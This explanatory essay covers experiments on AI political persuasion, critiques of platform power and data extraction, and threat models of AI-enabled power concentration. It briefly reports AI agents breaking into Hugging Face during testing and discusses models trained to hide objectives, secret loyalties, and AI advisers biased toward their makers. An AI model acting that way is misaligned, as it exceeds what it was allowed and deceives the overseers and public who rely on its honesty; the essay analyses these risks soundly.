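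In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after about nine minutes of conversation meant to change their minds. On average, the conversation moved their ratings by 9.4 points relative to those of people who had no such conversation. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

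The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then used that reply. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Prediction clearly helped to steer people in this case, and an organization with modest resources could use the same method.

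Giving the models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some tests details such as age and party, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Telling a model to use many facts and plenty of evidence had a much larger effect, making it 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. These results fit poorly with a theory in which companies gain power from intimate data, but they don't refute it, since a few survey answers reveal much less than years of searches or private messages.

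When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, because telling another model to invent information made it no more convincing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with a model or a human without knowing which. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising company, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of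 up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Many of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practice against the models and see what a model would have written in their place. They still trailed the models by 4.1 points. The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. A typical model reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters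 disappeared.

The same researchers tested whether people would act on what they had heard. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking with a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

### From one conversation to lasting control

Most of this influence fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 preprint, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a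 half months.

An effect of 1.9 points is impressive so long after a single conversation, usually of about 14 minutes. But the experiments gave the models favorable conditions. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and nobody in the conversation argued for the other side. A campaign would first have to get busy people to spend 14 minutes talking about politics with a machine, and its opponents could use the same models. The experiments show that a model can change what people say they think, and sometimes what they do with a small sum of money, but not that anyone could keep a population believing something it would otherwise stop believing.

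Repetition might change this. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs one has many chances to influence the same person. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would last longer or add up. They also point out that if rival campaigns depend on the same models, the developer could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

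### Which claims need strong persuasion

Zuboff's most alarming claims would hold only if companies could persuade people far more effectively than anyone has measured. Companies that could guarantee what people will do would have replaced individual choice, but the measured effects change the behavior of only a few people per thousand. Her other complaints, including that companies take data without asking and decide in secret what to do with it, don't depend on how well persuasion works. For example, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in order to change their emotions, which would have been objectionable even if their emotions hadn't changed. A company can also make money, or tip a close election, with effects as small as those in the experiments.

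Doctorow's account of monopoly doesn't depend on companies having strong powers of persuasion. His remedy is for governments to break up the largest companies, and it may even require persuasion to be weak. If one of these companies could control minds, breaking it up might only create several companies that could.

Some AI safety researchers worry that a small group could use AI to distort what the public and officials believe until they could no longer resist a seizure of power. This would require persuasion that lasts and that rivals can't undo, and the experiments give only limited support for that. The argument that AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers doesn't depend on such persuasion, though the result with the slowed-down models is still relevant to it. Those models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters, but an organization could run as many copies as it could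 afford, without having to recruit people who believed in its cause.

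## Platform power over users who cannot easily leave

A company that runs a service people need may have power over them even if it can't change their minds. Platform power over users means control over such a service's terms, the order in which it shows things, who gets access, and the data it collects. An online marketplace exercises this power when it raises its fees, moves a shop to the second page of search results, closes an account, or decides how long to keep records of what each customer viewed.

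A company can have this power without a high market share, because the power depends on how hard it is for users to leave. A bakery might sell 80 percent of the bread in a town, but its customers can easily switch if there is another bakery across the street. An email provider with 10 percent of the market can be much harder to leave for someone who has given her address to her bank, her doctor and three employers. Size sometimes makes leaving harder, as when people stay on a social network because all their friends use it.

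*Law for the Platform Economy* (Cohen, 2017) contrasts modern platforms with the Sears, Roebuck catalog, which sold goods by mail across the United States in the early twentieth century. A place in the catalog could make a manufacturer successful, but many refused one because Sears wanted larger quantities than suited them or because they feared a boycott by local shops. They could refuse because much commerce was still local. Businesses now must accept complex legal and technical conditions to use Amazon, Google, the iPhone's operating system or the Visa and Mastercard networks, and Cohen thinks they increasingly need such platforms to reach any customers.

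### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with a company or government can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice), and that loyalty makes them slower to leave. Zuboff argues in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that dependence has replaced all three. People now work, study, shop and see their doctors through the same channels that collect data about their behavior. They can't leave a process that companies have designed to go unnoticed, they have no reliable way to complain, and they stay because they see no alternative.

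Zuboff supports this with surveys. In one from 2015, 91 percent of respondents disagreed that a price discount was a fair trade for the collection of personal information "without my knowing", and 55 percent disagreed that better services were. If people object and stay anyway, loyalty is a poor explanation for why they stay. But respondents give up nothing by objecting in a survey, and someone can dislike tracking and still think the service is worth it.

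Apple's permission question is better evidence, because people's answers had consequences. When iPhone users could refuse tracking with one tap and keep the app, the large majority reportedly refused. Many of them had presumably put up with tracking, or not known about it, when avoiding it meant giving up the app. This supports Zuboff's claim about dependence, though it also shows that people can regain a choice without leaving. Apple could give them that choice because it sets the rules for every app on the iPhone, which is itself a form of platform power.

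Zuboff writes that "there can be no exit", but also that most people find it difficult to withdraw. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend, since people do abandon apps and even whole social networks.

### Secrecy and the right to decide

Zuboff's distinction between privacy and decision rights explains what people lose when they stay on a platform. A man who tells his brother that he is ill gives up some secrecy, but he chooses whom to tell. If an app infers the illness from his movements, he loses that choice, even if no employee ever looks at the result. Zuboff takes this view of privacy from US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, who wrote in 1967 that privacy involves the individual's choice to disclose what he believes, thinks or possesses.

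In Zuboff's account, users lost a choice to Google, which decided to keep their searches and how much the public would learn about this. Larry Page worried about a screen in the company's lobby that displayed a stream of search queries, and he tried to end an annual conference on the year's search trends. When the public learned in 2009 that Google kept search histories indefinitely, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff objects that search engines don't have to do this, and that Schmidt had presented a business decision as a technical necessity.

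A company could guard its records perfectly and still have made a decision that belonged to its users. Zuboff uses the example of the Nest thermostat to dispute the usual defense that users agreed to the terms. The thermostat came with a privacy policy, a terms-of-service agreement and a license agreement. Nest's apps could also collect data from connected cars, ovens, fitness trackers and beds, whose makers had their own terms. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who joined this network of devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. At ten minutes each, that would take about four working weeks.

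The figure describes an extreme case, because someone who connects the thermostat to nothing else has far fewer documents to read. The consequences of refusing Nest's terms are more troubling. According to Zuboff, the company would stop supplying the updates that kept the device safe and reliable, which could lead to anything from frozen pipes to failed smoke alarms. Nest had little power over buyers before the purchase, when they could still choose another thermostat. Afterward, a buyer who refused the terms had to live with a worse device or pay for a new one.

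### Data colonialism

Couldry and Mejias argue that the problem extends beyond a few companies, so people cannot escape it by choosing better ones. They say it "matters little" whether someone deletes an app or leaves a platform, and they expect little from companies that behave more ethically than their rivals. The "social quantification sector" they describe includes the makers of phones and smart devices, social networks, data brokers such as Acxiom and Equifax, and subscription services such as Netflix. It also includes ordinary companies that track their own workers and deliveries. Someone who quits Facebook can still have their data collected through their bank, employer and phone.

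They call the arrangements that make people's lives available for this collection "data relations" and expect them to become as normal as working for a wage. In their view, industrial capitalism could not have developed without the resources and profits of historical colonialism, and data extraction is now preparing a new stage of capitalism whose form nobody can yet see. They also compare the colonizers' belief in the superiority of Western reason with today's belief that large datasets give the best knowledge of the world.

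Zuboff also compares users to colonized peoples, writing that "we are the native peoples now", but she uses the comparison to show a break with earlier capitalism, in which companies needed the public as workers and customers. Couldry and Mejias (2022) see data extraction as part of a centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism, so they have less reason than Zuboff to miss the industrial economy that came before Google.

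The comparison has an obvious weakness. Colonizers deprived people of their land, often by killing them, while a company that copies a record of someone's movements leaves the person free to move. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the function of colonialism, which was to take resources and make the taking seem normal, and not its methods. This narrows their claim considerably. Their point about exit is stronger, since it depends only on how many organizations collect data and would hold even if the colonial comparison failed.

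### Why one person's consent affects others

In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that better contracts couldn't solve the problem of one person's data revealing information about others. Privacy law mostly deals with what she calls vertical relations, between a person and the company that collects their data. But companies value data largely because it tells them about other people, and she calls these connections between people horizontal. Someone who sends a DNA sample to the testing company 23andMe, for example, also reveals information about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to it.

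Advertising works in a similar way. Viljoen imagines that Google classifies her as a woman, a millennial, a cat lover and someone who lets her phone battery die. Google can then use what it learns from her to influence others in the same groups. Suppose a lender studies 10,000 volunteers and finds that those who let their batteries die miss twice as many loan payments as the others. It could charge a higher rate to an applicant who has the same habit but was not in the study. The lender still has to learn about the applicant's battery, so refusing to share data offers some protection. But in the genetic case, a relative's sample reveals part of a person's DNA whatever that person does.

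This is a serious problem for Zuboff's idea of decision rights, because each person who regained the right to decide would also be deciding for other people. Viljoen therefore rejects the two usual remedies, paying people for their data and giving them stronger personal rights over it. She thinks data collection is wrong when it creates or worsens unequal relations, such as exploitation or domination. She also thinks whole populations should govern it, ideally democratically.

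Viljoen's standard would forbid some collection that people have agreed to and allow, or even require, some that they haven't. She is wary of theories like Zuboff's that describe all extraction as "strip-mining" of people's inner lives, because a government may need data to find out which citizens need help. Anyone who believes that individuals should have a veto will find her standard hard to accept, since a majority could vote to collect data about a minority that objects. Her account of how data works doesn't depend on her remedy, though, and even a defender of the veto has to say whose veto counts when one DNA sample describes a whole family.

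### The laws behind the platforms

Cohen thinks law helped to build surveillance capitalism, whereas Zuboff often describes it as lawless, a business that grew where no law had yet reached. In *Law for the Platform Economy*, Cohen argues that companies, and the lawyers and lobbyists they employ, are already writing the law of the platform economy through many uncoordinated efforts to protect their own interests. Her essay on the "biopolitical public domain" explains that once the law treats personal information as raw material that anyone may take, it can also protect the methods a company uses to turn that material into knowledge.

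The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, compares Zuboff's and Cohen's books and prefers Cohen's. She notes that nobody formally owns data, but the law has let companies treat it much like property. For example, no one owns the fact that a certain person bought running shoes on Tuesday. But a company with a list of ten million such purchases can keep it secret, use contracts to forbid its partners from copying it, and sue an employee who takes it to a rival. The shoppers have no similar control over the list.

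Kapczynski also describes three arguments companies use to try to stop voters from changing these arrangements: that the US Constitution protects their trade secrets and data from government seizure or disclosure, that selling data is a form of free speech, and that international trade agreements limit what a national legislature may change. If courts accept such arguments, a majority that wants stricter rules may be unable to pass them.

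Zuboff and Cohen can both be right about the early years, because companies could benefit from laws that protected the data they had collected even while no laws stopped them from collecting it. Their disagreement still affects policy, because a legislator who believes Zuboff will look for new prohibitions, while one who believes Cohen will also look for existing legal privileges to repeal.

### From economic power to private government

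In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) extends her argument from users to governments. She claims that when companies make money from human behavior, economic concentration also concentrates the power to govern: "Oligopoly in the economic realm shades into oligarchy in the societal realm." She divides this process into four stages, each of which gives the companies a new kind of authority and sets up the next stage.

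Companies began by turning behavior into something they could sell, and so came to decide what anyone may know about people. They then gathered most of the data and computing capacity needed to learn from it, which made them the authorities on what the data shows. In the third stage, they learned to steer behavior from a distance. Zuboff's example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, though the experiments on persuasion support this stage less than her argument requires. In the last stage, governments depend on the companies' systems, including for data about their own populations, so the companies can set conditions for them.

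Her main example of the last stage is the dispute over phone apps that warned people they had been near someone with COVID-19. Apple and Google controlled the software on nearly all smartphones, and they barred apps that used their joint warning system from collecting location data, which some health authorities wanted. Many people would approve of this rule because it limited state surveillance, but it was made by two companies that voters in the affected countries could not replace.

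Zuboff doesn't think competition law can solve the problem. One company may dominate retail and another targeted advertising, but they share a business model, and breaking up either company would leave that model in place. She wants democracies to abolish the underlying trade in behavior, and writes that a society can have surveillance capitalism or democracy but not both.

The pandemic case is good evidence that a company can gain the power to govern, but weak evidence that selling predictions is the cause. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, and it could have set the same rule without ever selling predictions. Its power came from an operating system that people and governments couldn't do without. Zuboff now counts Apple among the surveillance capitalist giants, but Kapczynski found that Zuboff's 2019 book presented Apple as the example of a better capitalism. A theory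 that can place Apple on either side needs a clearer account of what selling predictions adds to the power a company already has when people depend on it.

### A subscriber with five years of memories

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an AI assistant. Over five years, it has stored notes on her health, work, family and how she likes her letters written. The company shows no ads, sells no predictions, and uses her data only to help her. In Zuboff's terms, there is no behavioral surplus, because the company extracts nothing beyond what the service needs, and no behavioral futures market. Zuboff's claim that paid products such as digital assistants are "merely hosts" for data extraction therefore doesn't apply to this company.

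The woman may still find it hard to leave. If an equally good rival charges $15, switching would save her $60 a year. But if she needs 20 hours to give the new assistant the information the old one has, and values her time at $15 an hour, switching would take $300 worth of her time, and she would need five years of savings to make up for it. The company that provides her current assistant could therefore charge her more than its rival does, even with only 5 percent of the market.

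She might avoid most of this effort by asking the old assistant to write down everything it knows about her and giving that to the new one. If that took an hour, the benefits of switching would outweigh the effort within three months. How dependent she is therefore depends partly on the company's terms, which determine whether she can export the memory, how complete the copy is, and whether a rival can use it. The company also has reasons to treat her well, since it loses her fee if she cancels and needs a good reputation to attract new subscribers.

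Cohen's argument about access fits this case easily, because Apple's operating system and the card networks can impose conditions without relying on advertisers. The company could close the woman's account, change the rules on how long it keeps her data, or have the assistant recommend its own travel service when she asks about a holiday. That bias could be harder to notice than bias in a search page, which at least shows other results. She has kept her decision rights only to the extent that she can inspect, correct and delete the memory, and refuse new uses of it.

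The subscription makes little difference to Couldry and Mejias, since they include Netflix and Spotify in the sector they criticize. But their theory then makes it hard to distinguish a memory that mainly serves the woman from one that mainly serves the company, and she would care about that distinction most. Zuboff's definition of surplus makes this distinction clearer. But Zuboff's proposed ban on selling predictions would not help the woman, because the company would still have the same control over the memory.

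Viljoen's argument applies to the assistant almost unchanged. In five years the woman has told it about her sister's divorce, her manager's drinking and her son's diagnosis. If the company later trained a new model on her conversations, what the model learned from her family could affect how it treated other families. She could agree to that, or delete everything and cancel, but her sister has never opened an account and would have neither option.

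## How advanced AI is said to concentrate power

The company behind the woman's assistant has power over her because she depends on it. The AI safety researchers worry more about what happens when companies and governments stop depending on people. Rose Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which AI systems become able to do most human work and only a few organizations control the best of them. One of these organizations might then pull far ahead by using its AI to build better AI, and existing laws and institutions might fail to restrain it.

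### Whether AI can replace most workers

80,000 Hours cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that all labor would be automated by 2116. Some gap is reasonable, since a hospital might keep its nurses long after a machine could do their work, but 69 years suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The survey shows that experts take full automation seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular date.

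Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that one developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system by 2030 if such systems become as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computing. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about efficiency. If the systems needed a thousand times as much computing as a brain, the same machines would do the work of 5 to 50 million people, which is still more than Amazon employs.

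People might respond by moving to work that machines do badly. If AI could design a house and obtain the permits in an afternoon, roofers would become the bottleneck, and their wages might rise. 80,000 Hours accepts this but thinks it could be temporary. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though nobody has yet built a robot that matches people at every physical task. Even while roofers did well, the owners of AI systems could gain more, because they could turn money into labor without hiring anyone.

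### Who gets the best systems

Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Serving one more customer costs little, and industries with this mix of costs tend toward natural monopoly, in which one large firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. A government might also merge the developers into a single project for security reasons, as a US congressional commission has urged.

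Access to the newest models could also narrow inside each developer. When Forethought published its report, many employees could use these models with few safeguards, and the public got restricted versions months later. As models become better at hacking or weapons research, companies will have good safety reasons to keep those abilities from the public and from most of their staff. A chief executive might still demand full access. Once AI systems do the research, companies will also employ fewer researchers who need access.

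Competition is the obvious reason to doubt that advanced AI will concentrate power. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, but that is still three companies rather than one. In September 2026, the commentator Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game". If he is right, the lead has changed hands and no company has yet built a decisive one.

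Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also keep access wide. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. How much protection they give depends on how far they lag behind private models and how fast AI is improving. Suppose the best open model is always six months behind the best private one. If AI systems double in ability every year by some measure, the private model is about 1.4 times as good. If AI-led research cuts the doubling time to two months, the private model is eight times as good. Open models also come without the chips to run them, so someone who can run a thousand copies of a model has a much smaller workforce than a company that can run ten million.

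Developers also have systems that outsiders can't use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some proposals for making AI safer could widen this gap between developers and outsiders. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk commented that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but then only the companies could use their strongest systems.

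### AI that improves AI

If AI systems could do all the research needed to build their successors, each improvement would speed up the next. 80,000 Hours calls this an intelligence explosion, and it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Whether it happens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. Progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some other limit, such as a shortage of chips. But if each improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress then slows even though AI is doing all the research.

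80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback may be this weak. The median respondent to the survey of AI researchers gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Even a strong feedback loop wouldn't guarantee a lasting lead, because a rival three months behind could soon have its own intelligence explosion.

Developers use AI heavily in their own work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* only that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Neither claim measures how much faster research has become. If programming took 40 percent of a team's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the team would work only about 1.7 times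 as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

By September, Amodei (2026) was claiming in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, partly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. This claim supports the feedback argument more directly than the programming figures do, but it comes from the head of a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

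### Checks that depend on people

Forethought argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey, and one who ignores a court needs officials to ignore it too. A ruler with a large enough AI workforce could do without these people.

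Institutions might adapt before this happens. 80,000 Hours points out that voters, journalists and civil society would try hard to keep their power, and that most people who hold power also stand to lose if a small group takes over. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. Forethought observed in April 2025 that no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency in AI development.

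The usual reply is that institutions will adapt too slowly. In June, Amodei welcomed policymakers' growing interest but thought their early actions were at least a year behind the technology. An election every four years is a weak check if the balance of power can change in six months. This reply works only if progress is very fast, so it depends heavily on AI-led research speeding up further progress. If that speedup is small, legislatures will have years to respond.

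Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not establish the others, and that handing decisions to AI does not by itself take power away from people. A government that lets AI systems run its tax office can still keep officials who understand the system and have the authority to replace it. The danger is greater where nobody has kept that understanding and authority.

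### AI-enabled power grabs

80,000 Hours describes three routes from these conditions to extreme power concentration. The most direct is a power grab, such as an AI-enabled coup. Forethought identifies three risk factors for such coups, all of which require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

One proposed way AI could concentrate power is through an AI workforce loyal only to one leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The leader could want this without planning a coup, since obedient systems are convenient for ordinary purposes. Militaries are cautious about new weapons and would probably notice the problem, but they might accept it during a war or an arms race.

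An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI developers, especially if AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed. A hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of systems to the next and eventually reach the military. Researchers have shown that they can train models to hide their objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes the results so far as very basic and easy to detect. Detection may improve as fast as concealment. Auditors could still miss a loyalty if the developer gave them too little access or had much stronger AI than they did.

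The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. The other two matter most when governments and militaries have widely adopted AI, but a group with exclusive access might not need that adoption. Exclusive access would also make it easier to create secret loyalties that nobody else could find.

80,000 Hours cites past coups as evidence that a small force can be enough to seize power. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But these coups succeeded partly because other armed people chose not to intervene. They also took place in countries with much weaker institutions than those of mature democracies, where coups almost never happen. Forethought claims that AI could also remove the protection these stronger institutions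 provide.

80,000 Hours regards a coup as one possible step toward extreme power concentration, particularly in a country that leads in AI. Even a successful coup would fall well short of that outcome, because no government today makes all the important decisions about the world.

### Economic forces

A group could also gain control by becoming extremely rich, especially where the "intelligence curse" had affected the government. In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined.

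Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It passes half of world output in about five years and reaches 99 percent in about 25. If its technology spreads and the rest of the world grows by 20 percent a year instead, reaching 99 percent takes about 71 years. The country would therefore have to keep its AI from others for decades and give up much profitable trade. 80,000 Hours acknowledges these difficulties and calls all its economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative". The most speculative is that the leader in AI could claim resources in space before anyone else.

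### Epistemic interference

People can resist a power grab or an economic takeover only if they understand what is happening and can act together. 80,000 Hours calls anything that erodes this ability "epistemic interference", whether or not someone intends it. Companies and governments may keep their strongest systems secret, or change may come too quickly for anyone without advanced AI to follow. People may rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that built them, and powerful groups may use AI to lobby or manipulate decision makers.

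80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, which supplies the AI advisers to a US government council overseeing AI. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's AI systems forecast economic collapse. Citizens who ask their own assistants about the merger get good arguments for it, because most of the assistants run on models from the two companies. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to because its decisions already favor them.

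For this scenario to happen, Apex's rivals, foreign governments and independent researchers would all have to miss the bias or fail to convince anyone of it. Most of the persuasion measured in experiments faded within months, but secrecy and speed don't depend on persuasion, and an adviser can mislead an official by leaving out an option. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts it would be enough without the others.

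### What developers say

Some of the strongest warnings come from Amodei, whose company builds these systems. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists those he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He worries about having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Forethought has almost the same concern.

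Amodei admits that he finds it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies. He thinks they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but that they control datacenters, understand the models best and can influence huge numbers of users. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he was uncomfortable with power concentrating in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". In the June essay, he argued that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. He gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of a check.

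Amodei's remedies could also concentrate power. In January he wanted the United States and its democratic allies to dominate AI so that they could contain autocracies. That might protect people in Taiwan, but it might also make an American leader's abuse of the same systems more dangerous. In September he proposed that leading companies slow down together and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators could help with one of Forethought's main worries, that outsiders won't know what a developer's internal systems can do. Coordination among the companies is riskier. *The American Conservative* warns that it would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules only rich ones could afford, and Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading developer could extend its advantage.

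Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the commercial race. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* makes a related complaint about the January essay, that Amodei treats this race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Both criticisms are reasons to want someone other than the developers to decide how to respond to the danger, though neither shows that Amodei is wrong about the danger itself.

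### Data, advertisers and users

Behavioral data plays almost no part in 80,000 Hours' argument. A developer gains its advantage from better models and more computing power, so a company that had never collected behavioral data could in principle follow any of the three routes. The argument also doesn't require advertisers or anyone else to buy predictions of what people will do, because an AI workforce could earn money by designing drugs or writing software.

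Users appear mainly as people who might receive biased advice or benefit from competition between developers. Amodei gives them a larger role, fearing that an AI agent could get to know someone over years and use that knowledge to shape all of their opinions. He thinks much more powerful models could do this to most people. Zuboff has a similar fear, but hers is about companies that want sales rather than a ruler who wants obedience.

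Leaving users out makes it easier to overlook how developers pay for their systems. Until AI workers can earn enough without outside customers, a developer needs either subscribers and business clients or investors who expect future profits. Losing customers could slow it down. 80,000 Hours expects revenue to lag behind the technology at first, because businesses take time to adopt it, but thinks investors would provide money in anticipation of later revenue. A developer could then survive for some time with few customers, as long as its investors still believed that AI would eventually replace a large share of the world's labor, which now costs about $50 trillion a year.

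## From needing users to not needing people

A company that sells predictions needs people to keep searching, scrolling and shopping, because that activity gives it its data and the audience advertisers pay for. It also needs those people to have money. The shoe shop in the auction example bids $2 for a click because some people who click will buy shoes, and it would stop bidding for people who couldn't afford them.

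An owner of AI that could do all human work might not need other people. The owner's machines could design products, run factories and guard buildings, and the owner could trade with others who had similar machines. People who neither worked for these owners nor bought from them would have no effect on their income. Zuboff had made part of this argument by 2019.

### Organic reciprocities

Zuboff calls the mutual dependence of firms and populations "organic reciprocities". Industrial firms needed people as workers and customers, so they had a reason to pay them tolerably well. Her symbol for this is the five-dollar day, the wage Ford introduced in 1914. She thinks globalization and the pursuit of shareholder value had already done much to destroy these ties, and that surveillance capitalism "completes the job".

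As evidence about workers, she compares Google and Facebook with General Motors. GM reached its highest market value, about $225 billion (apparently adjusted for inflation), in 1965, when it employed 735,000 people. By the end of 2016, Google was worth $532 billion and had never employed more than 75,000 people, while Facebook was worth $332 billion and had never employed more than 18,000. Market value per employee was therefore about $306,000 at GM, at least $7 million at Google and at least $18 million at Facebook.

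These figures show how few people the two companies employed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the economy needed workers. People Google didn't employ could work for its advertisers, and those advertisers needed customers who earned wages somewhere. Amazon, another of Zuboff's examples, employs about twice as many people as GM did in 1965.

Zuboff cares about employment because she thinks dependence on workers helped produce democracy. She draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who connect the growth of democracy in nineteenth-century Britain to industry's need for wage labor. British elites could have tried to crush the demand for reform, but the disruption would have destroyed much of what they gained from industry, perhaps including their fortunes. To show that customers also had leverage, Zuboff cites the historian T. H. Breen, who describes how American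 colonists responded to the Stamp Act of 1765 by refusing to import British goods.

Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism has an "extreme structural independence from people". That is too strong by her own account, in which people remain the raw material of the business. If a tenth of Facebook's users left, the company would lose roughly a tenth of its audience and of the data they supply. Leaving is hard, and she thinks users haven't yet recognized their common interests the way factory workers eventually did. But users who organized could withhold something the company can't do without. People whose work and data an AI owner didn't need would have no such leverage, however well they organized.

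### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* starts from the claim that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and keep its courts honest. Silicon Valley companies offered their engineers free meals and laundry because rivals wanted to hire them.

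A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it has less reason to invest in its citizens. It needs some people to get the oil to a port but gains little by educating the rest. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to resemble oil because building it takes enormous capital, a few organizations will control it, and the income from it won't depend on what most people can do.

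In their account, the change begins when AI can do a job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies stop hiring people for that job, and nobody has a reason to train for it. As this spreads, wages and income tax fall, and governments come to rely on taxing AI companies and the businesses that use their systems. Schools still cost as much to run but no longer add to future tax revenue. A government could still tax AI heavily to support its people, but it might fall behind a rival that let its companies reinvest the money. People who earn nothing have little to bargain with, so they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

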